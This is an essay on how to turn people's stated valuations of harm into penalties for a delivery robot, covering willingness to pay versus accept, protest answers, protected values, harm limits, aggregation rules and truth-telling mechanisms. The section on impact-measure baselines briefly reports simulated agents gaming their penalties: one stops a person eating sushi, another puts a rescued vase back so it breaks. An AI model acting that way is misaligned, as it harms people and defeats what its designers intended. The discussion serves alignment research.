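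Knetsch describes one case in which WTP is enough. If residents would pay a total of $6 to prevent a crossing, the robot should keep to the pavement whichever question is right, because the average WTA is almost never lower than the average WTP. If they would pay only $2, WTP alone doesn't determine the route. With a WTA of $14, the route depends on the choice of question for any saving between $2 and $14.

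### Who has the right to the flower bed

Better measurement can't settle whether to ask what people would pay to prevent a harm or what they would take to accept it. If the customer has a right to the shortcut, the residents would have to pay her more than $5 to give it up, but they would only pay $2. If the residents have a right to the flowers, the customer would have to pay them $14 to save $5. Neither deal would happen, so whoever starts with the right keeps it. Horowitz and McConnell point out that this makes the first assignment of rights one of the most important decisions, whereas economists usually expect later trade to correct a poor assignment.

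For damage to other people's property, the residents have the stronger claim, because they didn't order the parcel and gain nothing from the shortcut. Someone who wants to drive over a neighbour's flowers ordinarily needs permission, and using a robot doesn't change that. The same applies more strongly to injuries. In these cases, the penalty should start from the payment bystanders would accept for the harm.

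Extending this right to every effect on a bystander would make robots unusable. A resident may dislike the hum of a delivery robot on the pavement, but the pavement is for public use, and her neighbours don't compensate her for the noise of their suitcases. If she wants it quieter than ordinary use allows, it is reasonable to ask what she would pay. A designer therefore has to decide who holds the right for each kind of side effect, though law and custom already establish many of these rights.

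The decision also determines whose answers count. If the residents have the right, the customer can't waive it by saying flowers don't matter to her. When only the user is affected, as when a household robot scratches its owner's floor, the user's answers are enough. Some bystanders, such as small children and future residents, can't answer, so someone else has to answer for them.

Asking about payment also gives more weight to people with money, as Doshi notes. If a delivery company set its penalties by WTP, its robots would do more damage on poor estates than on rich ones, because poorer residents can't afford to pay as much. Richer people may demand more compensation too, but a lack of money doesn't prevent anyone from naming a high price.

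However, WTA may include compensation for feeling responsible for the harm, which doesn't belong in a penalty. Doshi cites an experiment by Rebecca Boyce and colleagues in which people were much more reluctant to sell an environmental object when they knew that the buyer would destroy it. Boyce and colleagues suggest that owning the object made people feel responsible for its fate. Part of the $14 might similarly compensate residents for feeling responsible for damage they agreed to, a feeling they don't have when a robot crushes flowers without asking them.

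Existing methods usually adopt one of these two framings without discussion. Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers what they would pay to replace a worse reply with a better one. When the worse reply is dangerous medical advice, this makes danger the baseline and safety an extra. Slack has the same bias when it is set by asking a user how many extra minutes she would let the robot take to keep a rug clean. If she were asked instead how many minutes the robot would have to save her before she accepted a dirty rug, her answer might be several times longer.

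### Baselines that decide what counts as a loss

Impact measures need a baseline from which to measure change, and the choice of baseline has much the same effect as asking people about rights. Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines.

The *starting state* is the world as it was when the agent began. A penalty measured from this baseline counts every later change against the agent, including changes other people make. In one of their simulations, an agent with this baseline took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it. On the housing estate, the same baseline would give the robot a reason to stop a resident from picking her own tulips. With a penalty of $14 instead of $2, the robot would give up seven times as much task reward to stop her.

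The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had never acted. Under this baseline, the robot has no reason to stop the resident from picking her tulips, because she would have picked them anyway. But in another simulation, an agent earned its reward by taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. The agent then put the vase back on the belt to match the baseline, in which the vase breaks.

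*Stepwise inaction* compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent no longer gains by putting the vase back, since the vase is already safe. However, the baseline also includes any damage already done, so once the robot has flattened the flower bed, it gains nothing by replanting it. Residents who have a right to the flowers would say it still owes them a flower bed. Knetsch reports that people often prefer having the damage repaired to being compensated in cash.

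The choice of baseline also affects whether an omission counts as a loss. Suppose the robot has watered the bed every day for a year and then stops, and the flowers die. This is a loss compared with the starting state, when the bed was healthy. It isn't a loss under either inaction baseline if the flowers would have died without the robot and stopping counts as doing nothing. Residents who had come to rely on the watering would probably see it as a loss.

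People can come to treat an arrangement as theirs just because it is the default. Knetsch describes how drivers in New Jersey and Pennsylvania chose between a cheap car insurance policy that limited their right to recover damages and an expensive one that didn't. The cheap policy was the default in New Jersey and the expensive one in Pennsylvania. Large majorities in both states kept the default.

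A designer who combines survey answers with an impact measure therefore needs the same baseline in both. Otherwise residents may say what they would accept for the loss of the flowers, while the agent calculates that they have lost nothing. The starting state is especially easy to get wrong because it depends on when someone switches the robot on. If the delivery company replaces its robot after the old one has flattened the bed, the new robot starts with no flowers to protect. Replanting them then counts as an improvement worth $2 to the residents, although they never agreed to any compensation for losing the original bed.

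## Refusals to price a harm, and extreme answers

Some residents won't give a usable price for the flower bed, however the designer asks. The designer has to turn each of their responses into a number or leave it out, and that choice can change the robot's route.

### Why people write zero

Answers that look alike can mean very different things:

| What the resident writes | What she means | What the designer learns about the harm |
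|---|---|---|
| "$0. I don't mind about the flowers." | A true zero | It costs her nothing |
| "$0. The company should pay." | A protest zero | Very little, since she may love the flowers |
| Nothing | A refusal | Very little, since she may be offended, confused or busy |
| "No sum would be enough." | She sincerely won't trade flowers for money | It matters a great deal to her, but there is no figure |

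Survey researchers usually ask people who offered nothing to explain why, then decide which reasons count as protests. In *Threatened Bird Valuation in Australia*, a survey of 645 people, 353 did not want to contribute to a fund for threatened birds. Of those, 37 per cent said they couldn't afford to and 32 per cent said they already gave to another cause. The researchers classed both reasons as true zeros, which makes sense for predicting donations. But someone who can't afford to donate may mind the loss of the birds as much as anyone, and counting her answer as zero when setting a penalty treats the harm as if it didn't matter to her.

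People who offer money can also object to the question. Frey and Pirscher (2019), in *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation*, asked 1,335 Germans how much more they would pay for eggs and pork if farmers treated the animals better, and collected reasons from people who offered money as well as from those who didn't. Protesters made up 32.3 per cent of the sample if everyone who gave a protest reason counts, but only 8.7 per cent if they must also have offered zero. Most surveys would miss the protesters who offered money because they ask for reasons only after a zero.

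Some of Frey and Pirscher's coding of protest answers is debatable. They counted "too difficult" or "I need more information" as a protest, though a confused person may have no objection to paying. They did not count people who said they had just made up a number, so dropping the protesters left those numbers in the average. In their comments, many people also objected to paying for one improvement at a time. They wanted a guarantee that the animals were well treated in every respect, and said they would pay a lot for it.

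### How common protests are

Meyerhoff and Liebe (2010), in *Determinants of protest responses in environmental valuation*, analysed 254 samples from 157 studies. Protesters made up 18 per cent of respondents on average and up to 59 per cent, according to Frey and Pirscher's summary. Meyerhoff and Liebe found that most of the studies did not adequately report how protests were identified or treated. Readers therefore often can't tell how much of a published value comes from the way protests were coded.

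*A meta-study investigating the sources of protest behaviour in stated preference surveys* (Mørkbak, Olsen and Meyerhoff, 2010) compared ten surveys with 22,049 respondents in total. The share of protesters ranged from 3.1 per cent in a survey about safer chicken fillets to 55.7 per cent in one about protecting the Wadden Sea coast from rising water. Part of that range comes from inconsistent definitions, as only some of the surveys counted people who answered "don't know" when asked for their reasons as protesters.

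Researchers usually delete protesters from the sample. This skews the results if protesters differ from other respondents, and Mørkbak and colleagues found that older people and poorer households were more likely to protest. Both groups tend to state lower amounts, so deleting protesters probably raises the average. In the published version of the study, Meyerhoff, Mørkbak and Olsen (2014) warn that removing protesters can bias the sample.

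Very high answers can affect average valuations more than zeros do. Twenty people in the German survey entered sums such as 9999999. If they explained that they were expressing how much they cared, and made no protest, Frey and Pirscher replaced the figure with the highest amount otherwise given, which was €30 for the chicken questions and €100 for the pig questions. Dropping the protest zeros raised the four average payments by 4 to 8 per cent, while dropping all unusually high answers lowered them by 27 to 40 per cent. The group most likely to give such answers was also the most altruistic in the survey and the most likely to belong to an animal rights organisation, so a designer who automatically discards outliers may exclude the people who care most.

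### One hundred gardens

Suppose the robot can also save $5 by cutting across a household's front garden, which harms only that household. The designer asks 100 households to put a dollar value on one crossing of their own flowers, and uses the mean as the penalty for every garden. Seventy households name sums that average $6. Twenty say no amount is enough, and ten write zero because they think the company should pay for its own damage.

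| How the designer codes the answers | Calculation | Penalty | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 count as zero | 420 / 100 | $4.20 | Garden |
| The 20 are left out and the 10 count as zero | 420 / 80 | $5.25 | Pavement |
| All 30 are left out | 420 / 70 | $6.00 | Pavement |
| The 20 count as $30 and the 10 as zero | 1,020 / 100 | $10.20 | Pavement |
| The 20 count as $1,000 and the 10 as zero | 20,420 / 100 | $204.20 | Pavement |

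The top row gives the lowest penalty because it counts the strongest objections as indifference. Leaving out all 30 amounts to assuming that they would have named $6 on average, like everyone else. The $30 row follows Frey and Pirscher's approach, if $30 is the highest sum any of the seventy named.

The designer can avoid some of this arbitrariness by working out where the decision changes. Even with the ten protests counted as zero, the mean passes $5 if each of the twenty people who said no amount was enough values a crossing at more than $4. They almost certainly do, so the robot should stay on the pavement, and the exact number used to code their answers doesn't matter. If the shortcut saved $50, the twenty would have to value a crossing at more than $229 each, and the designer can't tell from their answers whether they do.

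### Values that people say they will never trade

In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) studied people who resist trading certain things, such as a species or a human life, for anything else. They argue that these commitments, which they call *protected values*, are rules about actions more than judgements about outcomes. Someone who thinks it is wrong to cut down a large ancient forest may think it equally wrong to cut down a small one. Her answers would then not depend on the size of the harm, even if she had thought carefully.

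Taken literally, a protected value has an infinite price. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, point out that if one person gives a forest infinite value, the average is infinite whatever everyone else says. If another person gives infinite value to something that only cutting the forest could pay for, both averages are infinite, so comparing them can't show whether to cut it.

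Asking for a price can itself cause offence. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) call weighing something sacred against money a *taboo trade-off*. They asked 228 people to judge a hospital director's decision. In some versions, he could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. Readers' outrage averaged 5.71 on a seven-point scale when the director thought for a long time and kept the money for the hospital, and 1.51 when he quickly chose to save the boy. It averaged 3.43 when he saved the boy after long thought, so people blamed him for hesitating.

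In the other versions, the director had to choose between two sick boys, and readers thought better of him if he took his time. A survey that asks people to think hard about the money value of an injury may therefore provoke the refusals it is meant to avoid. But in a companion experiment with student political activists, libertarians were barely annoyed by proposals to buy and sell votes or body organs.

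Baron and Leshner tested whether people keep their protected values when pressed. In one experiment, they asked people to imagine a benefit great enough to justify an action they had ruled out. Among people challenged on half of the items, the share of protected values fell from 48 to 34 per cent on the challenged items and stayed about the same on the rest.

In another experiment, 49 people played a regulator deciding whether to approve genetically engineered wheat. In some cases they said they would accept the wheat only if it did no harm, or would reject it even then. But when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million, they approved it in 43 per cent of those cases. At a 1 in 10 chance of harm, they approved it in 7.5 per cent. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held".

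That claim is a little too strong, because people in the wheat experiment still refused most of the time at the lowest risk, and in a further experiment the overall share of protected values barely changed after the challenges (from 57 to 54 per cent). The samples were also small, the choices were hypothetical, and some participants may have given way because an experimenter was plainly inviting them to. Still, the results are good evidence that a designer shouldn't treat every "never" as an infinite value.

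Wording changes the answers too. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone describes it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred things. Adding money can have the opposite effect. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes a study in which people who held Iran's nuclear programme sacred were angrier about a proposed nuclear deal when it included a payment of $40 billion. A designer may therefore get more answers by asking people to compare one harm with another. But people who accept a trade under softer wording may still object to it, and the comparison must eventually be linked to the task reward.

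### Limits instead of prices

A designer can also respect a refusal to name a price by setting a limit on harm. The robot then looks for the policy π that will

maximise R(π) subject to H(π) ≤ d

where R(π) is the expected task reward, H(π) is the expected harm and *d* is the limit. This reverses the slack method, which limits the loss of task reward and minimises harm.

A positive limit on a harm still implies a price for it. Suppose the robot makes ten deliveries a day past the shared flower bed. Cutting across the bed saves $1 on one delivery, $2 on another and so on up to $10, and the designer allows four crossings a day. The robot crosses on the deliveries that save $10, $9, $8 and $7, and goes around the bed on the other six. A penalty of $6.50 per crossing would have produced the same routes.

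Mathematicians find this implied price with a *Lagrange multiplier*, written λ, which moves the limit into the reward:

R(π) − λ·(H(π) − d)

At the right λ, the best policy within the limit also maximises this expression. The multiplier λ measures how much task reward the robot would gain if the designer loosened the limit slightly. Here a fifth crossing would save another $6 and losing the fourth would cost $7, so any λ between $6 and $7 works. If the limit is so loose that the robot never reaches it, λ is zero. When the robot has only a few very different options, there may be no single λ that matches the limit unless the robot can choose between policies at random.

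Limits and penalties behave differently when conditions change. If the robot has twice as many deliveries, two at each level of saving, the $6.50 penalty allows eight crossings. The limit still allows four, but its implied price rises to between $8 and $9. A limit therefore suits a lawn that survives a few crossings a day but dies after ten. Setting one still involves a trade-off, though. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic argue in *Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values* (2017) that such implicit prices are inevitable once the stakes are high, because people can't spend without limit on every sacred cause.

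Setting the limit on expected harm at zero appears to avoid a price, but it can rule out every action. Suppose a robot on the pavement has a 1 in 10 million chance of being knocked into the flowers on any trip. Its expected harm is above zero, so the limit rules out the trip. If a parked robot could also roll into the flower bed, the limit permits nothing it can do. An infinite penalty fails in a similar way. Even a tiny chance of harm makes the expected penalty infinite, so the robot can't distinguish driving past the flowers from driving through them.

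A low limit on the probability of harm is more workable, and closer to what many of Baron and Leshner's participants accepted. The limit should cover the whole fleet, because robots that make a million trips a day, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of ruining a flower bed, will ruin one about every ten days. Baron and Leshner likewise point out that when a government policy repeats a small risk many times, it leads to a predictable number of losses.

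Another option is to ban an action, such as deliberately driving onto the flower bed, rather than an outcome. The robot can obey whenever the pavement is clear, and the ban matches Baron and Spranca's account of protected values as rules about actions. But if a child steps in front of the robot and it can only avoid her by swerving onto the flower bed, an absolute ban makes it hit her.

Bans therefore need an order of priority, and people seem willing to provide one. Baron and Leshner asked participants to choose between cuts to two government programmes that the participants had called protected. In about two thirds of cases, participants considered neither cut immoral. People can rank the bans without saying how much one outweighs another, because the robot only has to choose which ban to break.

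### Means, medians and money

Even if everyone names a sum, the designer has to combine very different sums. Stated amounts tend to have a skewed spread, with many small answers and a few huge ones, and Kahneman and colleagues note that a log-normal curve often fits such answers adequately. For that curve,

mean / median = e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the answers. If σ is 1, the mean is about 1.6 times the median, and if σ is 2 it is more than seven times the median. Small panels are unreliable as well. When Kahneman and colleagues simulated juries of twelve from individual answers about punitive damages, the rank correlation between juries' dollar awards was only 0.42.

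The median is much less sensitive to extreme answers. In the survey of 100 gardens, it falls among the seventy ordinary sums whether the designer codes "no amount is enough" as $1,000 or $1 million. The median also discourages exaggeration. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) imagine three people whose honest ratings of a chatbot's reply, on a scale from 0 to 10, are 3, 6 and 6. If the first person says 0 instead, the mean falls from 5 to 4, which is closer to the 3 that person wanted, but the median stays at 6.

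But using the median also means ignoring sincere strong feelings. Suppose a crossing costs sixty households $1 each and forty households $20 each. With the median of $1 as its penalty, the robot crosses every garden once, saving $500 but doing $860 of damage. With the mean of $8.60, it would have stayed on the pavement. A designer therefore has a reason to use the mean if they believe the high answers, and the median if they suspect those answers are false. Capping the answers is a compromise, but the designer then has to choose the cap.

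The mean also preserves the extra influence that richer people get when harms are valued by what people would pay to prevent them. Some economists correct for this with *distributional weights*, which give more weight to a poorer person's dollar. A simple version multiplies each payment by average income divided by the person's own income. Suppose the robot has to cross a garden on one of two streets. Households on the richer street earn $100,000 and would pay $6 to prevent a crossing, while those on the poorer street earn $25,000 and would pay $2. Without weights, the robot crosses on the poorer street. If average income is $50,000, the weighted values are $3 for the richer street and $4 for the poorer one, so the robot crosses on the richer street.

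The designer also has to weight the $5 saving by the recipient's income, or the two sides of the calculation will be in different units. Weighting may correct less than it seems to, because Kahneman and colleagues found that income explains little of why some people name large sums.

### Votes and models of disagreement

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use *social choice theory*, the study of voting and other collective decisions, to choose openly how to combine people's feedback. Developers who pool comparisons from many people are already using a voting rule, often without realising it. Some standard ways of training chatbots implicitly use the *Borda count*, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it.

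The Borda count can change its winner when someone adds a near-copy of an existing option. Suppose 60 residents prefer the pavement and 40 prefer the shortcut, so the pavement wins. The designer then lists a second shortcut one metre from the first, and everyone ranks it just below the original. With two points for first place and one for second, the pavement gets 120 points. The original shortcut gets 60 from the residents who prefer the pavement and 80 from the others, so it wins with 140, even though nobody has changed their mind about the flowers. An agent that generates many similar plans could create this problem constantly.

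Other voting rules avoid this problem, but residents can't vote on every route. Conitzer and colleagues suggest training a model to predict how each member of a representative group would rate an option, then combining the predicted ratings with a rule the developer has chosen deliberately. This makes the choice between a mean and a median explicit, though the quality of the result depends on the accuracy of the predictions.

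Some methods for learning from several people assume that they all want the same thing. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) assumes that all the teachers share one true reward and differ only in how often they make mistakes. If a gardener and a customer want different things, this method treats their disagreement as error.

*Distributional preference learning*, which Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts a range of scores for each outcome instead of a single one. A mean of $6 per crossing could come from 100 households that each put the harm at $6, or from 94 that don't mind and six that put it at $100. A penalty based on the mean is the same in both cases, and it keeps the robot out of every garden. If the predicted range were wide, the robot could ask each household before crossing, use the 94 gardens whose owners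 don't mind, and save $470 without harming anyone.

A wide spread can also come from careless answers, which designers may be tempted to correct. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether someone could abuse such corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. Asking each household also doesn't work for the shared flower bed, because residents disagree and the robot must either cross it or avoid it for all of them.

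## Incentives and question formats

A resident who says she would pay 15 cents to keep the robot off the flowers doesn't have to pay it. If she would really pay only 10 cents, the 5-cent difference is hypothetical bias. Economists have tried to reduce this bias by giving people something to gain from a truthful answer or something to lose from a false one.

### Stated and real payments

Reviews of earlier experiments disagree about the size of the gap between stated and real payments. In 2005 James Murphy and colleagues found a median ratio of stated to real payments of 1.35 across 28 studies. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, pooled 115 comparisons from 77 studies and found an average overstatement of 21 per cent. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* reports that stated payments were 3.2 times real ones on average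 across 159 comparisons.

Suppose the residents' answers imply a penalty of $6 per crossing, and the shortcut still saves $5:

| Assumed overstatement | Corrected penalty | Route |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6.00 | Pavement |
| 21 per cent | $4.96 | Flower bed |
| 1.35 times | $4.44 | Flower bed |
| 3.2 times | $1.88 | Flower bed |

Even the smallest correction changes the route, but the bias depends on the question, so dividing every answer by a fixed factor would be a mistake. *Quick but not dirty*, a summary from Schmidt's own institute, the Marketing Center, reports that indirect methods, which infer a price from choices between products, overstate that price by 10 percentage points more than direct questions do. Marketing researchers had assumed that indirect methods were more accurate. The reported difference counts somewhat against comparisons that include money as an option, although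 they may still reduce embedding.

When people are asked hypothetically what payment they would accept, they can overstate or understate it. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) describes a 1979 experiment in which goose hunters' hypothetical asking prices for their permits were about 60 per cent too high. In *Cheap Talk with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Lee, 2023), people asked hypothetically would give up Facebook for a week for a median of $4.94, while people facing a real offer wanted $15.61. Part of the difference may be compensation for the monitoring that came with the real offer.

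Real payments are not always a good standard for judging survey answers either. Carson and Groves (2011), in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, object that many tests compare promised donations with actual ones. A resident who wants a fence round the flower bed has reason to promise a lot, so that someone starts a collection, and then to give nothing, hoping her neighbours will pay. Her promise overstates what the fence is worth to her and her donation understates it, so the gap exaggerates the survey's error. They also point out that surveys give slightly lower values on average than estimates based on what people do, such as how far they travel to a lake.

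### When the truth is the best answer

In 2007 Carson and the economist Theodore Groves published a theory of when people have a reason to answer truthfully. The theory depends on *consequentiality*, a respondent's belief that their answer may affect what is done and what they pay. An early draft, written with Mark Machina, appears in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000).

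Suppose the delivery company asks residents to vote on a plan to keep the robot off the flowers for a year and charge every household *c* dollars. The plan is worth *v* dollars to one resident. Let q₁ be the chance that the company adopts the plan if she votes yes, and q₀ the chance if she votes no. By voting yes instead of no, she gains an expected

(q₁ − q₀) × (v − c)

If a yes vote makes the plan even slightly more likely, a resident can expect to gain from voting yes when the plan is worth more to her than it costs. At a charge of $10, she should vote yes if the plan is worth $12 to her and no if it is worth $8. She doesn't need to guess how her neighbours will vote. The same holds if the vote is only advisory, or if the company asks only a random sample of residents.

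If a respondent's vote has no effect, the formula gives zero whatever she says, and economic theory makes no prediction about her answer. Carson and Groves therefore consider it pointless to judge surveys that can influence decisions by experiments in which people know their answers have no effect.

The company must also be able to enforce the charge. If payment is voluntary, a respondent can vote yes to get the plan started and then refuse to pay. Questions about new products have the same weakness, since a yes may bring the product to the shops without obliging anyone to buy it.

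Finally, the vote must not affect what the company offers next. Carson, Groves and Machina give the example of American school boards that can propose a cheaper budget after losing a vote. Someone who prefers the first budget to no increase may still vote against it to get the cheaper one. Likewise, a resident who expects the company to offer a plan again for $5 may reject it at $10, even if it is worth $12 to her.

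The NOAA panel's recommended format, a yes-or-no vote on a stated tax, can meet these conditions. According to a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, no format with more than two possible answers can make answering truthfully best for everyone without assumptions about their preferences. Johnston and colleagues, twelve specialists who updated the panel's guidelines, still prefer a single yes-or-no question for shared goods, but would not present it as a referendum where referendums aren't held. They also dropped the panel's requirement for a "no answer" option, because people who choose it tend to vote no when it is unavailable.

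In theory, people have a reason to be honest but little reason to think hard. If one vote changes the chance of adoption by one in a thousand, a resident who values a $10 plan at $12 gains an expected fifth of a cent by voting for it.

A respondent may also vote as if the price were different from the one in the question. In the Southern California survey, people who expected the one-time tax to recur were willing to pay less, and people who paid no tax were willing to pay more. Surveys assign prices at random, so some will look implausible. Rheinberger and Schläpfer accept the proof in Carson, Groves and List's *Consequentiality*, a later version of the theory, but doubt that it applies to votes with randomly assigned costs.

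### A vote on baseball tickets

In *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits*, Carson, Groves and colleagues (2004) tested the theory at a sports-card show in Tucson. Groups of visitors voted on whether everyone present should pay $10 and receive a ticket stub from a game in which the baseball player Cal Ripken Jr. broke a world record. A majority was enough in some groups, while in others a die roll then determined whether the result would count.

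| Chance that a majority vote would count | Voted yes | Voters |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45.8% | 96 |
| 80% | 41.3% | 46 |
| 50% | 48.1% | 52 |
| 20% | 44.0% | 50 |
| 0% | 60.3% | 58 |

As the theory predicts, support was about the same whenever the vote might count, and higher when it could not. But the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a true difference of 15 percentage points between the 20 per cent group and the 100 per cent group. A 20 per cent chance is also much larger than the influence most survey respondents can expect to have.

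In two other groups, a majority vote guaranteed the tickets and the die decided only whether people paid for them. Support was 58.2 per cent when the chance of paying was 80 per cent and 71.4 per cent when it was 20 per cent. Carson and colleagues treat this as evidence that people misstate their preferences when it benefits them. A simpler reading is that people honestly accepted a better offer, since the expected price had fallen to $8 in the first group and $2 in the second.

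Other evidence suggests that a slight chance of influence is not enough. *Truth in Consequentiality* (Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau, 2012) found in a field experiment that truthful answers were possible if people saw "more than a weak chance" of influencing policy. This fits the Quebec wetlands survey, in which the gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay was smaller among people who thought their answers mattered.

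People also make mistakes even when telling the truth is in their interest. Researchers can check for this by telling participants how much money each outcome will bring them. In Philippe Polomé's 2003 experiment of this kind, about half answered truthfully, 41 per cent understated the value and 12 per cent overstated it. Carson and Groves say that complicated decision rules generally seem to cause more mistakes than a simple vote.

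### Other ways to ask for a price

A single vote is only one of several common formats:

| Format | What the respondent does | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended question | Names any amount | Produces many zeros and a few enormous sums |
| Payment card | Picks an amount from a printed list | The range of the list influences the answer |
| Repeated bidding | Accepts or rejects a price that moves in small steps | The opening price influences the final one |
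| Two votes | Votes at one price, then at a higher or lower one | The second answer often conflicts with the first |
| Single vote | Votes once at a stated price | Each answer contains very little information |

The open-ended question can give people a reason to misstate their values, although it looks the most useful format for setting a penalty because it produces an amount for each person. The best answer for the person giving it depends on how she thinks the designer will use it. Suppose residents expect that protecting the flowers will cost each household $10. A resident who values the protection at $6 would lose $4 if it went ahead, so her best answer is zero. Another resident values it at $25. If she thinks the designer will add up the answers and compare the total with the cost, she should name a huge sum. If she fears that generous answers will raise her own bill, she should say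 $10, just enough to count as a supporter.

Open-ended questions brought many zeros and lower averages than yes-or-no votes, though many economists had expected mostly huge sums. Carson and Groves argue that strategic answers explain this pattern, but concede that some of the zeros may come from indifferent people. A designer can't tell from the amounts alone which zeros are strategic.

Payment cards, which list prices for people to choose from, have become popular because people find it easier to pick an amount than to invent one. Carson and Groves suggest that the list also makes people less certain what the project will cost, which gives those who want it a reason to answer closer to their true value. They conjecture that the resulting estimates will be low, but not drastically so.

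The opening price in repeated bidding influences respondents' answers, perhaps because they reasonably take it as a clue to the real cost. This can't explain why students' social security numbers affected their bids for a keyboard, because those numbers contained no information about its cost.

Alaska's national survey after the *Exxon Valdez* spill asked each household to vote twice, at different prices, to narrow the range for its value. But a second price suggests that the price is negotiable. Someone who accepted $30 may refuse $60 even if she would pay it, because the programme was apparently available for $30. Someone who refused $30 may also refuse $10, hoping for a still better offer. Two votes therefore tend to give more precise but lower estimates than one.

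### How little one vote reveals

A single yes-or-no answer shows only whether a person's value is above or below one price. Such answers are enough to estimate willingness to pay if the data are plentiful and tidy. In a textbook example from Whitehead and colleagues, 1,000 answers are spread over ten prices, and support falls from 91 per cent at the lowest price to 2 per cent at the highest. Six ways of estimating willingness to pay from these answers all give between $18 and $21.

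The 120 real data sets in their 2025 review were smaller, with 433 people on average, and much messier. In 22 per cent of the comparisons between prices, support did not fall as the price rose. On average, 23 per cent of people still said yes near the top of the price range, so the mean depended on a guess about how much more they would have paid. One standard estimator was negative or statistically indistinguishable from zero in 28 per cent of the data sets. Such imprecision can also hide hypothetical bias. With another common estimator, the difference between real and hypothetical payments was significant in only eight of 15 comparisons.

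If the designer divides the estate's forty households among six prices, each price gets six or seven votes, far too few to estimate a total. The format better suits a company whose robots work on hundreds of similar estates.

Asking each person to vote on several plans provides more data but can weaken the incentive to answer truthfully. The flower bed can have only one rule, so a resident may vote against a plan she finds acceptable so that her favourite has a better chance. *Truth in Consequentiality* gives conditions under which a series of votes still gives people an incentive to answer truthfully. In an experiment, researchers can strengthen this incentive by promising to act on the result of one vote chosen at random, but Carson and Groves doubt that survey respondents would believe such a promise.

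### Warnings, certainty ratings and bonuses

The least expensive remedy is a script, which economists call *cheap talk*, that warns people about hypothetical bias and asks them to answer as if the payment were real. Some scripts say that other respondents have claimed they would pay when they wouldn't. Carson and Groves object that a respondent might then give a lower answer for the wrong reason, because she concludes that the product disappointed buyers or that people could avoid paying. They prefer scripts that only ask people to check what they can afford, though these too mention only reasons to pay less.

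Another remedy is to ask people who say yes how certain they are, and count the uncertain ones as no. If 60 out of 100 residents say yes but only 35 are "very sure", the designer counts 35 as yes. This usually brings stated payments closer to real ones, but the designer has to choose the cutoff, and a cutoff that works for consumer goods may not work for damage to a garden. Carson and Groves cite an experiment by Vossler and McKee in which asking about certainty made people appear uncertain even when they had no reason to be.

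The *Bayesian truth serum*, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, pays people for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Everyone answers the question and also predicts how others will answer. The main part of the score is

ln( actual share giving the answer / predicted share )

If the group predicts that 20 per cent will say yes and 30 per cent do, each yes answer scores ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Each no answer scores about −0.13, because 70 per cent said no and the group had predicted 80. The method assumes that people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, and so expect it to be more common than the group predicts. Answering truthfully is then the best strategy, provided that everyone else does the same.

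Lee tested these remedies by asking people whether they would give $5 they had earned to children with cancer. When the choice was real, 29.7 per cent gave the money, while 61.3 per cent said they would when it was hypothetical. Cheap talk lowered the hypothetical figure to 47.9 per cent, the truth serum to 45.3 per cent, and the two together to 29.5 per cent, almost exactly the real figure.

The combination did less well in the Facebook test. It raised the median asking price from $4.94 to $11.58, still below the real $15.61. Lee asked another group to imagine the monitoring as well, and that group gave $15.00. Lee also checked whether the remedies made larger corrections where the bias was larger. Across six social media apps, the correlation was 0.36 for the combination and −0.09 for cheap talk alone, but six apps are too few to show that the combination corrects larger biases more.

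### Making false answers costly

The *Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism* can reward people for truthfully stating an amount. Suppose a household names the lowest payment it would accept to let the robot cross its front garden. The company then draws a price at random. If the price is at least as high as the household's amount, the robot crosses and the household receives the drawn price. Otherwise, the robot stays out.

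If a crossing really costs a household $6, the household can't gain by naming another amount. If it says $8 and the company draws $7, it misses a $1 profit. If it says $4 and the company draws $5, it receives $5 for $6 of damage.

In the Environmental Law Institute volume, Carson, Groves and Machina argue that this fails in an ordinary survey because the agency would have to promise not to use the amounts for anything else. A robot's designer has the same problem, because the designer collects the amounts to train a penalty. A household that expects its answer to affect later crossings of its garden has a reason to exaggerate, unless the company uses the amounts only to set penalties for other people's gardens.

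The shared flower bed needs a different mechanism, because a crossing affects everyone. *The Human Side of Mechanism Design* (McFadden, 2007) considers two that could be used with juries valuing public projects. Under one of them, the *Groves–Clarke mechanism*, a person whose answer changes the decision pays for the loss this causes to others. Suppose the other residents' losses from a crossing add up to $4.50. The customer's $5 saving outweighs them, so the robot crosses unless the last resident reports a loss of more than 50 cents. If she does, the robot stays on the pavement and she pays 50 cents, the net loss to everyone else. If her true loss is only 30 cents, exaggerating enough to stop the crossing would leave her 20 cents worse off.

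The calculation assumes that each dollar is worth the same to a resident however much she has already paid. Residents can also defeat the mechanism by colluding. If two neighbours each claim a loss of $100, neither answer changes the decision by itself, so neither neighbour pays.

### Labellers with nothing at stake

Most of these remedies assume that the person answering cares about the outcome. A paid labeller in another city may influence the robot with her answer, but the loss of the flowers and the robot's detour make no difference to her, so Carson and Groves's theory predicts nothing about what she will say.

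Paying labellers by the hour rewards them for turning up, and paying them per item rewards speed. Whitfill and Slocum paid bonuses for agreement, which rewarded labellers for guessing each other's answers. Bayesian truth serum would reduce the incentive to follow the majority, but the labellers would still be outsiders judging effects on other people's property, such as a garden.

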